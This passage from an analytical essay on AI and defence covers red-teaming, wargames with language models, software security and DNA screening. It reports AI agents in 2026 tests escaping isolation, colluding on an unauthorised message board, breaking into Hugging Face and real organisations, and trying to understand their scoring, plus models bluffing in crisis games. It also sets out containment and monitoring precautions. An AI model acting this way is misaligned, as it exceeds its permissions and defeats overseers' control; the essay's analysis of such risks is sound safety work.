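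A margin helps when an estimate is wrong. It helps much less when all the interceptors fail for the same reason, since seven per drone are no better than three if one jamming method blinds them all. It also doesn't reveal attacks that nobody simulated. Russian planners could have made the drones in their simulations twice as fast without discovering that Ukraine might deliver them to bomber bases by truck. A red team can find such an attack only if it is free to question the setup of the simulation, including where the attack begins.

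### Estimating what nobody has found

When two red teams search the same design separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use similar arithmetic to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by tagging a first catch, releasing it and counting the tags in a second. If one team finds 60 flaws and the other finds 50, with 30 on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so it seems to find about half of what is there. Its 50 flaws would then be about half the total, which puts the total at about 100. Together the teams have found 80 (60 + 50 − 30), which leaves about 20 undiscovered.

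In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap. Chance alone makes this estimate rough, and with these counts, anywhere from about 5 to 35 unseen flaws would be unsurprising.

The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are about equally easy to find. Two teams that use the same AI model, or models trained on similar data, will probably notice the same flaws, which makes the design look safer than it is. Suppose the design still has 100 flaws and the teams still find 60 and 50, but 45 are on both lists. The formula now gives a total of about 67. The teams have found 65, with the second team adding only five, so about two flaws seem to remain when the true number is 35.

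Organisers can check for this by planting flaws. If the teams find only 12 of 20 planted flaws, they are probably missing many real ones too. But organisers can only plant flaws they can think of, and the dangerous ones may be different. A third team that works differently is a better check. If human engineers or another developer's model find ten new flaws when the formula gave an estimate of two remaining, that estimate was too low.

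Comparing the teams' lists gives an estimate that leaves out flaws no team is able to find. If the design had another 50 weaknesses that depended on some effect nobody had studied, the lists and the estimate would be the same. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. An estimate of 20 undiscovered flaws is still a good reason to delay deployment, but an estimate of two is only a weak reason to go ahead.

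### Testing an agreement with a rival

A rival government could be an excellent third team because it has its own models and engineers, and a strong motive to find what its counterpart missed. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* suggests in a footnote that open exploration of options, together with AI analysis by several countries, "would enable massive red-teaming". In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler adds that this analysis could be open-source. Each side could then rerun it on its own computers instead of accepting the other's conclusions.

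He doesn't describe the procedure, but it could naturally start with a draft treaty. Suppose the United States and China were considering one that capped long-range missiles but not short-range interceptors. Each government could ask its red teams to find the fastest way to break out of the treaty without inspectors noticing. If a Chinese team found that a factory could turn interceptors into strike missiles within a month, both governments would have a reason to fix the draft, since either might be the victim.

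The incentives are worse when the rival tests defences that already exist, because it gains more by hiding a flaw in them than by reporting it. A shared design doesn't remove the temptation, because the country that finds a flaw could repair its own copy and leave the other's alone. Planting flaws to check whether the rival reports them would expose a government that reported almost nothing, but not one that reported 49 easy flaws and hid the fiftieth to use in a war. Joint testing therefore suits agreements and general designs much better than the details of deployed forces.

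Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, want to keep the sensitive testing among allies. They would build on cooperation between the American and British AI safety institutes and welcome China into wider discussions of common safety problems. They doubt that past arms control is a good template, noting that Washington and Moscow took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement. Their plan is much easier to start than Drexler's, but it would do little to convince Beijing that American defences have no offensive purpose. It would also exclude the testers most likely to notice flaws that the allies miss.

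*Coercive Cooperation* claims that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." Drexler calls this a truism, and as worded it is one, because he could blame any failed defence on badly positioned resources. No joint exercise could therefore settle it. A red team can only test a version that specifies where the resources are, how many there are and what they may do. Governments need to know whether that version holds before they give up weapons.

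### How the Pentagon overruled a red team

A red team can find a fatal flaw without prompting any change. In the summer of 2002, the US military's Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million war game that combined computer simulation with live exercises to test new ideas about networked warfare. It was set in Iran, although the enemy regime behaved more like Iraq's, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002).

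Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the blue team, which represented the United States, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team. As Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* recounts, Van Riper knew that his side was technologically weaker. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to prevent interception, and then struck first. Missiles from commercial ships and from aircraft that kept radio silence overwhelmed the fleet's defences. OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* puts the losses at 16 ships, while the headline of The National Interest's *19 Warships, Including a Navy Aircraft Carrier, Were 'Sunk' in 10 Minutes* puts them at 19.

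The organisers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. Van Riper said they then ordered his forces to reveal the position of some units, barred certain weapons and forbade them to fire on approaching aircraft. He gave up command of the red team partway through. The memo *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), dated three days before the exercise ended, has a heading about limits to the red team's free play "that could influence evaluation of the concepts". Joint Forces Command's report later conceded that these constraints had ended up scripting a blue victory.

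Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval matters, defends the decision to restart. The exercise was meant to test operational concepts and train people, and sending everyone home after the first battle would have been a waste. A carrier group also has much less room to move and hide in an exercise than in a real war, so Van Riper's success may be weaker evidence about real combat than it seems.

This is a good reason for refloating the ships but a poor one for the later restrictions. Organisers can reasonably tell a red team not to repeat an attack it has already demonstrated, so that they can learn about something else. But they can't then treat the rest of the exercise as evidence that the new concepts would work against an opponent free to choose its own attacks. The loss of the fleet was also a result, and the organisers should next have found out how much of it was due to the exercise's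 artificial conditions.

An earlier game, Unified Vision 2001, had gone wrong in a similar way. According to War on the Rocks, the controllers told Van Riper that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles. The blue commander had never known where they were, but the controllers assumed that future American sensors would find them. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the exercise had corroborated its concepts. Drexler wants simulations to resolve doubts in the attacker's favour, but the controllers resolved them in favour of the side whose concepts were being tested.

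AI removes the practical excuse for such decisions, because a simulation can let the red team win on the first day and start again a minute later. Analysts can report that a surprise attack succeeded in 3,000 of 10,000 games and list the assumptions behind each game. But officials would still set those assumptions and decide which games to publish. Zelikow and colleagues say that AI companies should not evaluate their own work, and neither should a defence ministry that has spent hundreds of billions on a shield. A government could reduce the problem by fixing the rules beforehand, recording every later change and giving the red team the right to report to the legislature without the ministry's approval.

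### AI models as opponents

A list of flaws doesn't account for how enemies will adapt to a defence, as Russia did when it fitted jet engines to its Shahed drones. The red team must therefore keep working after deployment, and the defender has to repair a weakness faster than an enemy can find and exploit it. A repair that takes three months is fast enough if an enemy needs six months to develop a new kind of attack, but too slow if AI cuts that time to six weeks. Testing a defence or a treaty against an enemy that adapts requires a simulation whose players respond to one another, and researchers have begun to use language models for this.

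In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and chose its actual one. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Because announcements and actions were separate, Payne could see when a model was bluffing.

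The models bluffed often and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, though full strategic attacks were rare. None chose to surrender or make a real concession, however badly it was losing. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to retreat. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when the game had a deadline.

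Twenty-one games are a small sample, and the players had only the information in the text. The results do suggest that such models can play a cunning and deceptive adversary, which is what a red team needs. But the results are poor evidence of how human leaders behave, since no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. How much this mismatch matters depends on what is being tested. A missile shield designed against an opponent that never backs down has an extra margin of safety, but a treaty tested against the same opponent may appear hopeless even if real governments would keep it.

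A treaty could pass or fail a simulated test depending on which company's model played the rival. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, alongside classic strategies such as tit for tat. They varied the chance that each match would end after the next round and collected nearly 32,000 written explanations of moves. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores, and Anthropic's were the most willing to resume cooperation after a betrayal.

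In their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation more readily than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Models also often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. These models are now old, and newer ones may have different biases. A joint red team would still need to look for such biases, because each government would suspect them in the other's AI.

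Checking AI red teams against people helps show which results to believe. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared more than a hundred national-security experts with language models simulating the same teams in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but they differed significantly over particular actions, which matter a great deal to designers of a defence. The simulated teams could also be more aggressive. It would be prudent to run the same test with several models and some human players, and to distrust any conclusion that appears with only one of them.

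### Whether testers can check one another

An AI tester might miss a flaw, report one that doesn't exist, or find one and hide it. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says that trust should come from giving systems opposed roles, such as competitor, critic and monitor, rather than from assuming that any single system is reliable.

The AI systems might collude. In 2019 Drexler listed conditions that make this hard. There should be many systems, with different training and opposed objectives. Each should receive only the information its task requires and answer once, with no memory of earlier questions. One honest critic should be enough to spoil a deception.

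If each of five critics has a 30 per cent chance of concealing a certain flaw, and they decide independently, the chance that all five conceal it is about 0.2 per cent. If they are five copies of one model and behave identically, the chance is still 30 per cent. The same reasoning applies to honest mistakes, so using critics that really are different helps with both problems, though it can't help with a flaw that none of them is able to find.

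Drexler's conditions fit a question-and-answer system better than the design loop. A red team needs a memory to learn from earlier rounds which repairs the blue team has made and which attacks nearly worked. The memory also lets it recognise its partners and coordinate with them over time. One compromise would be to start each round with a fresh copy of the red-team model and give it a written record that other systems and people have inspected. This would probably make the search somewhat worse, because inspectors would have to leave out anything they didn't understand.

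### The tests that escaped in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on offensive cyber tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. *AI 183 Pre Post Mortem* notes that OpenAI published an account of what went wrong in late August, along with partial outside analyses by METR and Redwood Research.

METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

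The incident counts somewhat against the claim that collusion is fragile, since Drexler expected large numbers to make it harder, yet hundreds of agents worked together. The absence of his other conditions partly explains this: the agents came from one developer, had similar tasks, and found a way to communicate. The attack also went ahead even though about 500 agents stayed out, whereas Drexler's arrangement depends on one dissenter being able to stop a plot. The incident shows that agents meant to be kept separate may not stay that way, and that a few hundred agents declining to take part is no protection unless someone hears from them. It doesn't refute Drexler's design, which OpenAI wasn't using.

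Anthropic disclosed a similar problem at the end of July. Its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that people had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July). Leicht's *Locked Down* describes Anthropic's systems launching cyberattacks from inside the testing environments of the UK's AI Security Institute.

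A test of national defences would call for agents at least as capable as these, with instructions to think about more destructive things. Several precautions follow from the incidents:

- The targets should be simulations or copies, on machines with no physical connection to outside networks. A setting that merely forbids access can be wrong.
- Organisers should assume that agents will try to communicate, and search for hidden channels before and during the test.
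- Different systems from those under test should monitor it, and a person who doesn't answer to the test's organisers should be able to stop it.
- The agents should have no access to the scoring system. An agent that attacks the scorer is dangerous, and its score is worthless as evidence about the defence.

Complete isolation makes tests less realistic, because simulated targets leave out much of what makes real ones hard to defend. This seems acceptable for tests of missiles or drones, since engineers can search for attacks in a sealed simulation and then try selected ones on a firing range, with people in control of the weapons.

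The results need as much protection as the agents. If a red team finds 80 ways through a country's air defences and repairs take a year, an enemy who obtains the report during that year could use it to plan an attack. Zelikow and colleagues compare the problem to vaccine research, in which scientists sometimes create dangerous pathogens to learn how to counter them. They expect governments to need AI models trained and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm, partly because building such models is a good way to learn the signs of a hostile programme. They want governments to regulate this work as strictly as research on the most extreme biohazards. They also cite RAND researchers who think the highest level of security for AI systems isn't feasible without significant government help.

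The need for defensive testing can also become a reason to develop AI faster. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the need to build defences against other AI was the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). Defenders need testers about as capable as the attacker's AI, but a state that trains a stronger red team has also trained a stronger attacker, and its rival can't easily tell whether it wanted the model for defence or attack.

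Joint tests would make an escape by AI agents much more serious. If American and Chinese agents were searching a shared design for weaknesses and some of them broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on who could shut the test down, which logs each would hand over, and how long each would wait for an explanation before responding.

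## Software security as a test of the idea

Software provides more evidence about AI's effect on attack and defence than any other field. A web browser runs on millions of computers, and every copy of the same version has the same flaws. The company that makes the browser and a criminal who wants to break into it can search the same code with the same AI model. If both find the same flaw, the criminal can use it to attack, and the company can write a patch that changes the code to remove it. The outcome depends largely on who searches first and how quickly the patch reaches the browser's users.

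Software suits mutual defence in that copying a patch costs almost nothing, so a repair by an American company also protects a Chinese bank that runs the same program. But when the ratio of attack to defence costs favours attackers, rivals can't easily compensate by agreeing to keep attacking forces small, because a limit on searching for flaws would also make it harder for defenders to find flaws to repair. Software defences therefore have to hold against attackers with good tools.

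### From discovery to installation

A repair usually goes through five steps:

1. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the program's maintainers.
2. The maintainers confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is.
3. They write a patch and check that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else.
4. They release the patch.
5. Each organisation that runs the program installs it.

AI has sped up the first step most. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. The fourth step also starts a race, because attackers learn from a public patch that older versions have a flaw. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch by the time attackers can exploit the flaw is in danger.

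Suppose a cloud provider and a hospital run the same program, which has 100 flaws. Engineers find and patch 10 of them in a year, and attackers need 30 days after each patch to build an attack on unpatched systems. The cloud provider installs patches within a day. The hospital takes 60 days because it has to check each update with the makers of its medical equipment. Now suppose AI lets engineers find 40 flaws a year and lets attackers build each attack in two days. The table gives exposure in flaw-days, the number of flaws multiplied by the number of days attackers could use each one.

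| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws patched in a year | 10 | 40 |
| Flaws nobody has found yet | 90 | 60 |
| Cloud provider's exposure to patched flaws | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital's exposure to patched flaws | 300 flaw-days | 2,320 flaw-days |

The cloud provider is better off, since fewer unknown flaws remain and it installs every patch in time. The hospital also benefits from fewer unknown flaws, but its exposure to known ones rises almost eightfold. Faster discovery would have raised that exposure to 1,200 flaw-days even if attackers still needed 30 days. To bring it back to 300, the hospital would have to install patches within nine and a half days.

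Whether the hospital is worse off overall depends on how many of the 30 extra flaws attackers would have found by themselves. If they would have found most of them, a late patch is better for the hospital than none, but if they would have found very few, the engineers' search has mainly given attackers a list of ways in.

Many organisations resemble the hospital. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes them as "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. It cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and only 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication.

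Murphy and Stone think that a shortage of skilled attackers has partly protected such firms. If breaking into a small company would earn a criminal $20,000 and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth making only if it costs less than $2,000. If it takes $5,000 of an expert's time, the criminal will look for a richer target. If an AI model can do it for $200, the small company becomes worth attacking too, and is in much more danger even if it has done nothing differently.

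In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that used its coding agent. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a state-sponsored group targeted about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski add that AI-run campaigns had so far exploited weaknesses that organisations already know how to fix, such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

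### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a two-year contest to see whether AI could find and patch software flaws by itself. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2025 final, which had seven of the original 42 teams. Their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 projects based on real open-source programs. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in credit for language models.

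The organisers planted 63 flaws in these programs and invented most of them for the contest, so that the AI models couldn't have learned the answers in training. A patch earned up to six points, and proof that a flaw existed earned up to two. Teams lost points for being slow or for submitting too many wrong answers.

Together, the seven systems found 86 per cent of the planted flaws (54) and patched 68 per cent (43), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 per cent. Each task cost about $152 on average, and teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, with 12 patched.

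These totals combine seven systems, so a single system would probably find and repair fewer flaws. Many of the planted flaws were also fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 using ordinary automated testing without a language model. They think a system that applied such standard methods reliably could have finished in the top three.

Reliability was the main reason for the gaps between teams. Team Atlanta, whose system kept working throughout, won with 393 points to the runner-up's 219. Two strong rivals stopped scoring partway through, probably after a project that needed about a terabyte of disk space overwhelmed their systems. Defenders who want to protect a whole country with such tools would have to solve these mundane problems too.

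The wrong patches are more worrying. Zhang and colleagues gave two general-purpose AI repair tools the same flaws, with proof of each one, and had experts review every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts found that between 38 and 46 per cent of these patches were wrong. Some stopped the program from crashing without removing the cause, and others changed what the program did in ways its tests didn't cover. The contest's two highest-ranked systems did better, with 16 to 21 per cent of their patches wrong.

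If AI writes 1,000 patches a month and a fifth are wrong, people may have to review all 1,000 to find the 200 bad ones. When patches are easy to write, much of the work shifts to checking them. Cautious organisations may also install updates more slowly, since a bad patch, like an attack, could stop a hospital's equipment.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The contest measured defence without any attackers, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well AI models attack simulated company networks with little or no active defence. Its simulation "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

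In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could take over small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. As of July, AISI still listed the lack of active defenders as a limitation of its simulations.

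AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder network with no route to success deliberately built in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had strict controls on administrators' accounts and automated protection on its computers. But it had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to the attack. AISI published the results on 1 December. The table compares them with earlier results, including those in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

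| Network | Model and date of results | Runs completed | Defence during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company) | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3, July | 1 of 10 | None |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 | None |
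| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol, December | None | Automated protection, no responders |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December | 11 of 11, plus one that a technical fault cut short | Automated protection, no responders |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 | Automated protection, no responders |

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 to take it over. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

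The test was easier than AISI intended in some ways. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than they should have had, though they still had no passwords. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, turned off one of the network's standard protections. But according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI thinks the results are a lower bound and that a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

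The Zero Energy results are strong evidence that careful preparation isn't enough if nobody is watching. They are much weaker evidence about *R*, the ratio of attack to defence costs. A security team that noticed the attack after three hours could have disconnected the affected machines while the model still had twelve hours of work to do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March that AI attackers tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, though it was describing older models. A more informative test would put an AI defender on the network and vary both sides' budgets until the attack failed.

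The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the December results as proof that AI can break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could take over some British companies' networks by themselves. Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh also advised organisations to fix flaws within hours, but two thirds of businesses in a survey that Murphy and Stone cite had no policy of fixing them even within two weeks.

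### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies can help defenders search for software flaws first by giving them a new model before attackers have anything as good. LRQA's *The Defenders Window*, a report from a security company, names two such programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.5 Cyber only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The public versions of GPT-6 Astra have safeguards against cyberattacks that the versions AISI tested lacked. A safeguard that stops a criminal may also stop a hospital from testing its own network, so defenders may need special access to use the model fully.

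There are many more claims about these programmes than public measurements of their results. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 in a test by the security firm XBOW. This shows that early users had a better tool, but not how many flaws they fixed with it.

A British government trial, separate from the companies' programmes, provides better figures. Teams from nine public bodies spent a month using frontier models to search government code that was already public. They identified 407 possible weaknesses for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The fees exclude staff time, which probably cost more, since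 people had to check the models' findings and put the repairs through the normal process. Some of the weaknesses were already known and under control. AISI ran a similar two-week search of its own research platform and fixed several real problems.

The government teams found that how they organised the search mattered more than which model they used, and that many models slightly behind the frontier were about as good at scanning code as those at the frontier. If so, both defenders and attackers can do much of this work without special access. The choice of model mattered more in the Zero Energy tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successors always succeeded. A head start may therefore help defenders more against long, complicated attacks than in finding ordinary flaws.

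Any head start is also short. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the best closed ones. He expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. If defenders spend one month searching for flaws and another writing and checking patches, organisations have two to four months left to install them. The hospital in the example would barely manage that, but a machine whose maker has stopped issuing updates would get no benefit.

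Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate Americans from foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and on 1 July Fable became available abroad again with stricter safeguards.

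An exclusive head start can also make a rival feel less secure. If only American and allied defenders can use the best model, China may see its own networks becoming relatively easier to attack, and it can't know that the United States is using the model only for repairs. Patches to software that both countries use reduce this problem because Chinese users can install them too. But American defenders have little reason to repair software used only in China, even though American intelligence agencies have good reason to search it for vulnerabilities.

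### Proving that software is correct

Testing can reveal a flaw but can't show that none are left. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of flaw by proving mathematically that code meets its specification, an exact description of what the program should do. For a program that picks the larger of two numbers, the specification might require the result to be at least as large as both and equal to one of them. A proof covers every pair of numbers the computer can represent, not just the million or so that testers might try.

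But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be incomplete. If engineers forgot to specify that the result must equal one of the two numbers, a program that always returned the largest number the computer can store would pass.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009 a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein and Gernot Heiser finished proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code always do what their specification requires. This rules out crashes and many of the memory errors that attackers commonly exploit. The team later extended the proof to the machine code that the computer runs, for some types of processor. They also proved that, when engineers configure the kernel correctly, one program can't read or change another's data without permission.

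The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The hardware works as its documentation describes.
- The start-up code and a small amount of code written directly for the processor are correct, because the original proof did not cover them.
- Nobody learns secrets from how long operations take, which the proof also leaves out.
- The specification describes what the users need.

The proof does not cover the programs that run on top of the kernel. A hospital's database could still have flaws, but the kernel could stop an intruder in the database from reaching an infusion pump's controls on the same machine. DARPA tried this arrangement on an unmanned helicopter, and a red team that controlled one part of its computer could not break out and reach the flight controls.

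Writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about twenty, including the development of methods and tools that others could reuse. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. The team estimated that verifying a second, similar kernel would take about six person-years.

AI is well suited to reducing this effort because a small, trusted program can check every step of a proof. Engineers don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, and a mistake wastes time without making the software less safe. People still have to write the specification and decide whether it is right, which is harder to automate. It remains uncertain how much AI had reduced the work needed for a proof like seL4's by late 2026.

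AI would have to save an enormous amount of labour to make verifying ordinary software practical. Wireshark, a network analyser used in the AI Cyber Challenge, has 4.9 million lines of code. At seL4's original rate of about 430 lines per person-year, verifying it would take more than 11,000 person-years. Even if AI did 99 per cent of the work, more than 110 person-years would remain, and engineers would have to update the proof whenever the code changed. Murphy and Stone accept that some well-equipped companies may be able to verify all their software, but they don't think most firms could.

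Drexler's expectation that provably secure software will come early is therefore more plausible for small, critical components than for all the software a country runs. Those components could still be very useful, for example in devices that inspectors must be able to trust.

### Whether the flaws run out

The optimistic case rests on Garfinkel and Dafoe's point that a fixed program has a finite number of flaws, so defenders who search hard enough should eventually find nearly all of them. Defenders also have a head start, because a company can search new code before releasing it, when most attackers have never seen it. For old code, it can use the engineers who know it best. In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers had known about. Woodward and Rogoyski report that this discovery let developers patch the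 flaw before the attackers could use it.

The opposing case is that programs keep changing. Murphy and Stone point out that new features, suppliers' changes and even security patches can add flaws. They also cite Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to produce more, and more complicated, software for defenders to protect. People with little coding experience can now have AI write programs, and some of that code ends up inside companies.

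Suppose a company's software has 200 flaws. New code adds 60 a year, and engineers remove 30 per cent of the total each year, so the number stays at 200. If AI helps them remove 60 per cent a year, the total falls towards 100. But if AI also doubles the amount of new code without improving its quality, the code adds 120 flaws a year and the total rises back towards 200. If the company then searches new code before release and catches 90 per cent of its flaws, only 12 a year get through, and the total falls towards 20.

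I find the optimistic case convincing for companies that search their code before release and can update every copy automatically, because AI lets them find flaws cheaply and fix them before attackers find them. I find it much less convincing for organisations with old equipment, few staff and suppliers that have gone out of business. Any flaw found in their systems but left unrepaired helps attackers, and such systems may remain in use for decades.

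A country depends on both kinds of organisation. An enemy that can't break into a large cloud provider may attack a water company, so the defences of the strongest firms are a poor measure of the country's safety. The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted attacks recently hit even large public bodies, namely the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget identifies the British target as the Department for Work and Pensions, where some online services were down for days.

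A government could therefore do more for its country's safety by helping the slowest organisations than by giving the fastest ones a better model. It could pay hospitals and water companies to replace equipment that no longer receives updates, or require manufacturers to support new equipment for as long as people are likely to use it. Both policies would be slow and expensive compared with a £13,000 search, but a government can adopt them without a rival's agreement and without giving the rival a reason to feel threatened.

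## Defence against engineered pathogens

Many analysts think biology favours attack, mainly because a contagious pathogen copies itself at no further cost to whoever released it. If infections double every three days and nothing slows them, one case becomes about a thousand in a month and a million in two. Nurses have to give a vaccine one person at a time, whereas a software patch can reach a million computers in a day. The cost of an attack hardly depends on how many people it harms, while the cost of vaccines and treatment rises with every person who needs them. *R*, the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's, may therefore be far below 1.

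Attackers can't control whom a contagious disease infects, so it may spread to their own side. That gives most governments a good reason not to release one, but it wouldn't deter a group that wants to kill as many people as possible. Such groups have mostly lacked the skill to carry out such an attack. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and infected nobody, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain.

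### Whether AI can replace laboratory skill

AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI also helps novices do the laboratory work itself. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its published genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the goal. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off.

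Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, a sizeable effect in either direction can't be ruled out. When the researchers later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The AI users also got further through nearly every procedure. But the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

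The trial used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have long surpassed, so it is a useful baseline but weak evidence about the risk in late 2026. It also provided a stocked laboratory, whereas a real attacker would first have to obtain the materials, which is when the first layer of defence acts.

### Screening DNA orders

A company that makes synthetic DNA can compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and what the work is for, then fills or refuses the order. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. A provider that skips screening may therefore win orders from those that screen.

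ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that every £1 the UK spends on screening DNA synthesis orders prevents £3.50 in losses. It also reports that firms with roughly 80 per cent of the world's synthesis capacity screen voluntarily. The remaining firms are a serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one supplier. Buyers can also evade screening by splitting an order into pieces that look harmless separately, or by making DNA on a benchtop synthesiser, a machine small enough for an ordinary laboratory.

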